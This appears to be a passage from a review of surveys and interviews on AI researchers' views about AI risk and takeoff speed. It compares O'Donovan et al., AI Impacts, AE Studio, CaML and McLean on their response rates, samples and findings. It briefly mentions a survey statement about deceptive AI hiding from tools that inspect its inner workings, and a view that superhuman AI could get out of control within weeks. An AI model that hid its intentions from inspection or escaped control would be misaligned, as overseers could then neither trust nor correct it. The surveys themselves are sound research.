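O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in the summer of 2024 and compared some of their answers with surveys of the British public. The researchers were more optimistic overall. 9% thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 28% of the public, but both groups named disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime as the three main harms. The survey item closest to takeoff was the statement that AGI is inevitable, and 51% of the researchers agreed with it. The published results do not cover how fast AI would progress afterwards.

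About 3% of the researchers named existential risk when asked what worried them most. This is compatible with AI Impacts' median estimate of a 5% chance of extinction, because a researcher can hold that estimate and still worry most about disinformation, which is already happening. The 3% also excludes related answers that O'Donovan and colleagues put in other categories, including "alignment and control", which made up another 4%.

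O'Donovan and colleagues criticise AI Impacts for treating researchers as forecasters with special knowledge, which they think hides how uncertain and divided researchers are. AI Impacts responds to this kind of criticism by arguing that even rough guesses disprove the common belief that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. It also criticises the response rate in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey. The reported rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the questionnaire, but the 4,260 people whose answers were analysed were about 4% of those invited.

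### Later studies of safety researchers

In 2024 AE Studio, a technology company that also does alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, mostly recruited through a post on the forum LessWrong. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, by Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, reports no question about takeoff. Respondents did say how far they agreed that AGI, and separately superintelligent AI, would arrive within five years. But these answers don't show how quickly they expected one to follow the other, since someone who agreed with both might expect a quick transition, or might expect AGI next year and superintelligence four years later.

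The AE Studio survey shows why impressions of what a field believes need checking. Respondents gave their own views and then predicted the community's. Most did not expect AGI within five years but wrongly thought that their colleagues did. They predicted much more accurately which research directions their colleagues found promising. EarlyVelcro in 2019 and Byrnes in 2025 both described a consensus about the future of AI, the kind of belief that respondents had misjudged in their colleagues.

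Only about 40% of the AE Studio respondents had been involved in alignment for two years or more, so most had entered the field after both the scenario survey and the risk survey. Even well-matched surveys from 2021 and 2024 would mostly have compared different people.

In July 2026, Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to show compassion for all sentient beings, asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to respond to 15 statements. A panel of 14 researchers had already responded to 14 of them. CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* covers subjects such as animal suffering and whether deceptive AI could hide from tools that inspect its inner workings, but it reports nothing about takeoff speed.

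A commenter pointed out that about five of the 14 panel members worked mainly on animal welfare or digital minds, which is not typical of alignment research. CaML agreed to make this clearer. The panel's makeup affected its answers to a statement that, at the margin, work on risks of extreme suffering from AI matters more than work on existential risk. On a scale from −5 to +5, the panel averaged +1.2 and the forum readers averaged −1.2. A respondent also complained that "post-AGI" could describe a time that had already arrived or one that never would, depending on the definition.

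Of these later studies, only *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) recorded views on takeoff. McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Four thought a "hard takeoff" was likely and one thought it was unlikely. McLean used the term for a very rapid advance to human-level AI and superintelligence, within months, days or even hours, once AI can do most AI research.

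McLean did not cover every topic in every interview, so the other 12 may have held any view. The share who thought a hard takeoff likely could be anywhere from 24% (four of 17) to 94% (16 of 17). Nobody from MIRI, whose staff are the best-known believers in fast takeoff, was available for an interview. AI Impacts had sought out optimists for its 2019 interviews, whereas McLean looked for varied opinions and senior people, so the two sets of interviews do not show that opinion had swung back towards fast takeoff.

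Some of the interviewees' views are also hard to classify as fast or gradual. Ajeya Cotra expected the transition to take between several months and a couple of years, which could happen with or without a sudden jump in AI's abilities. David Krueger found it highly plausible that the world would go from having AI that was disruptive but not revolutionary to having superhuman systems out of control in less than a month. He thought self-improvement could cause this, but so could countries abandoning safeguards under geopolitical pressure, or AI systems suddenly gaining access to more computing power or to robots. In the last two cases, the world could change within weeks even if AI's abilities improved smoothly.
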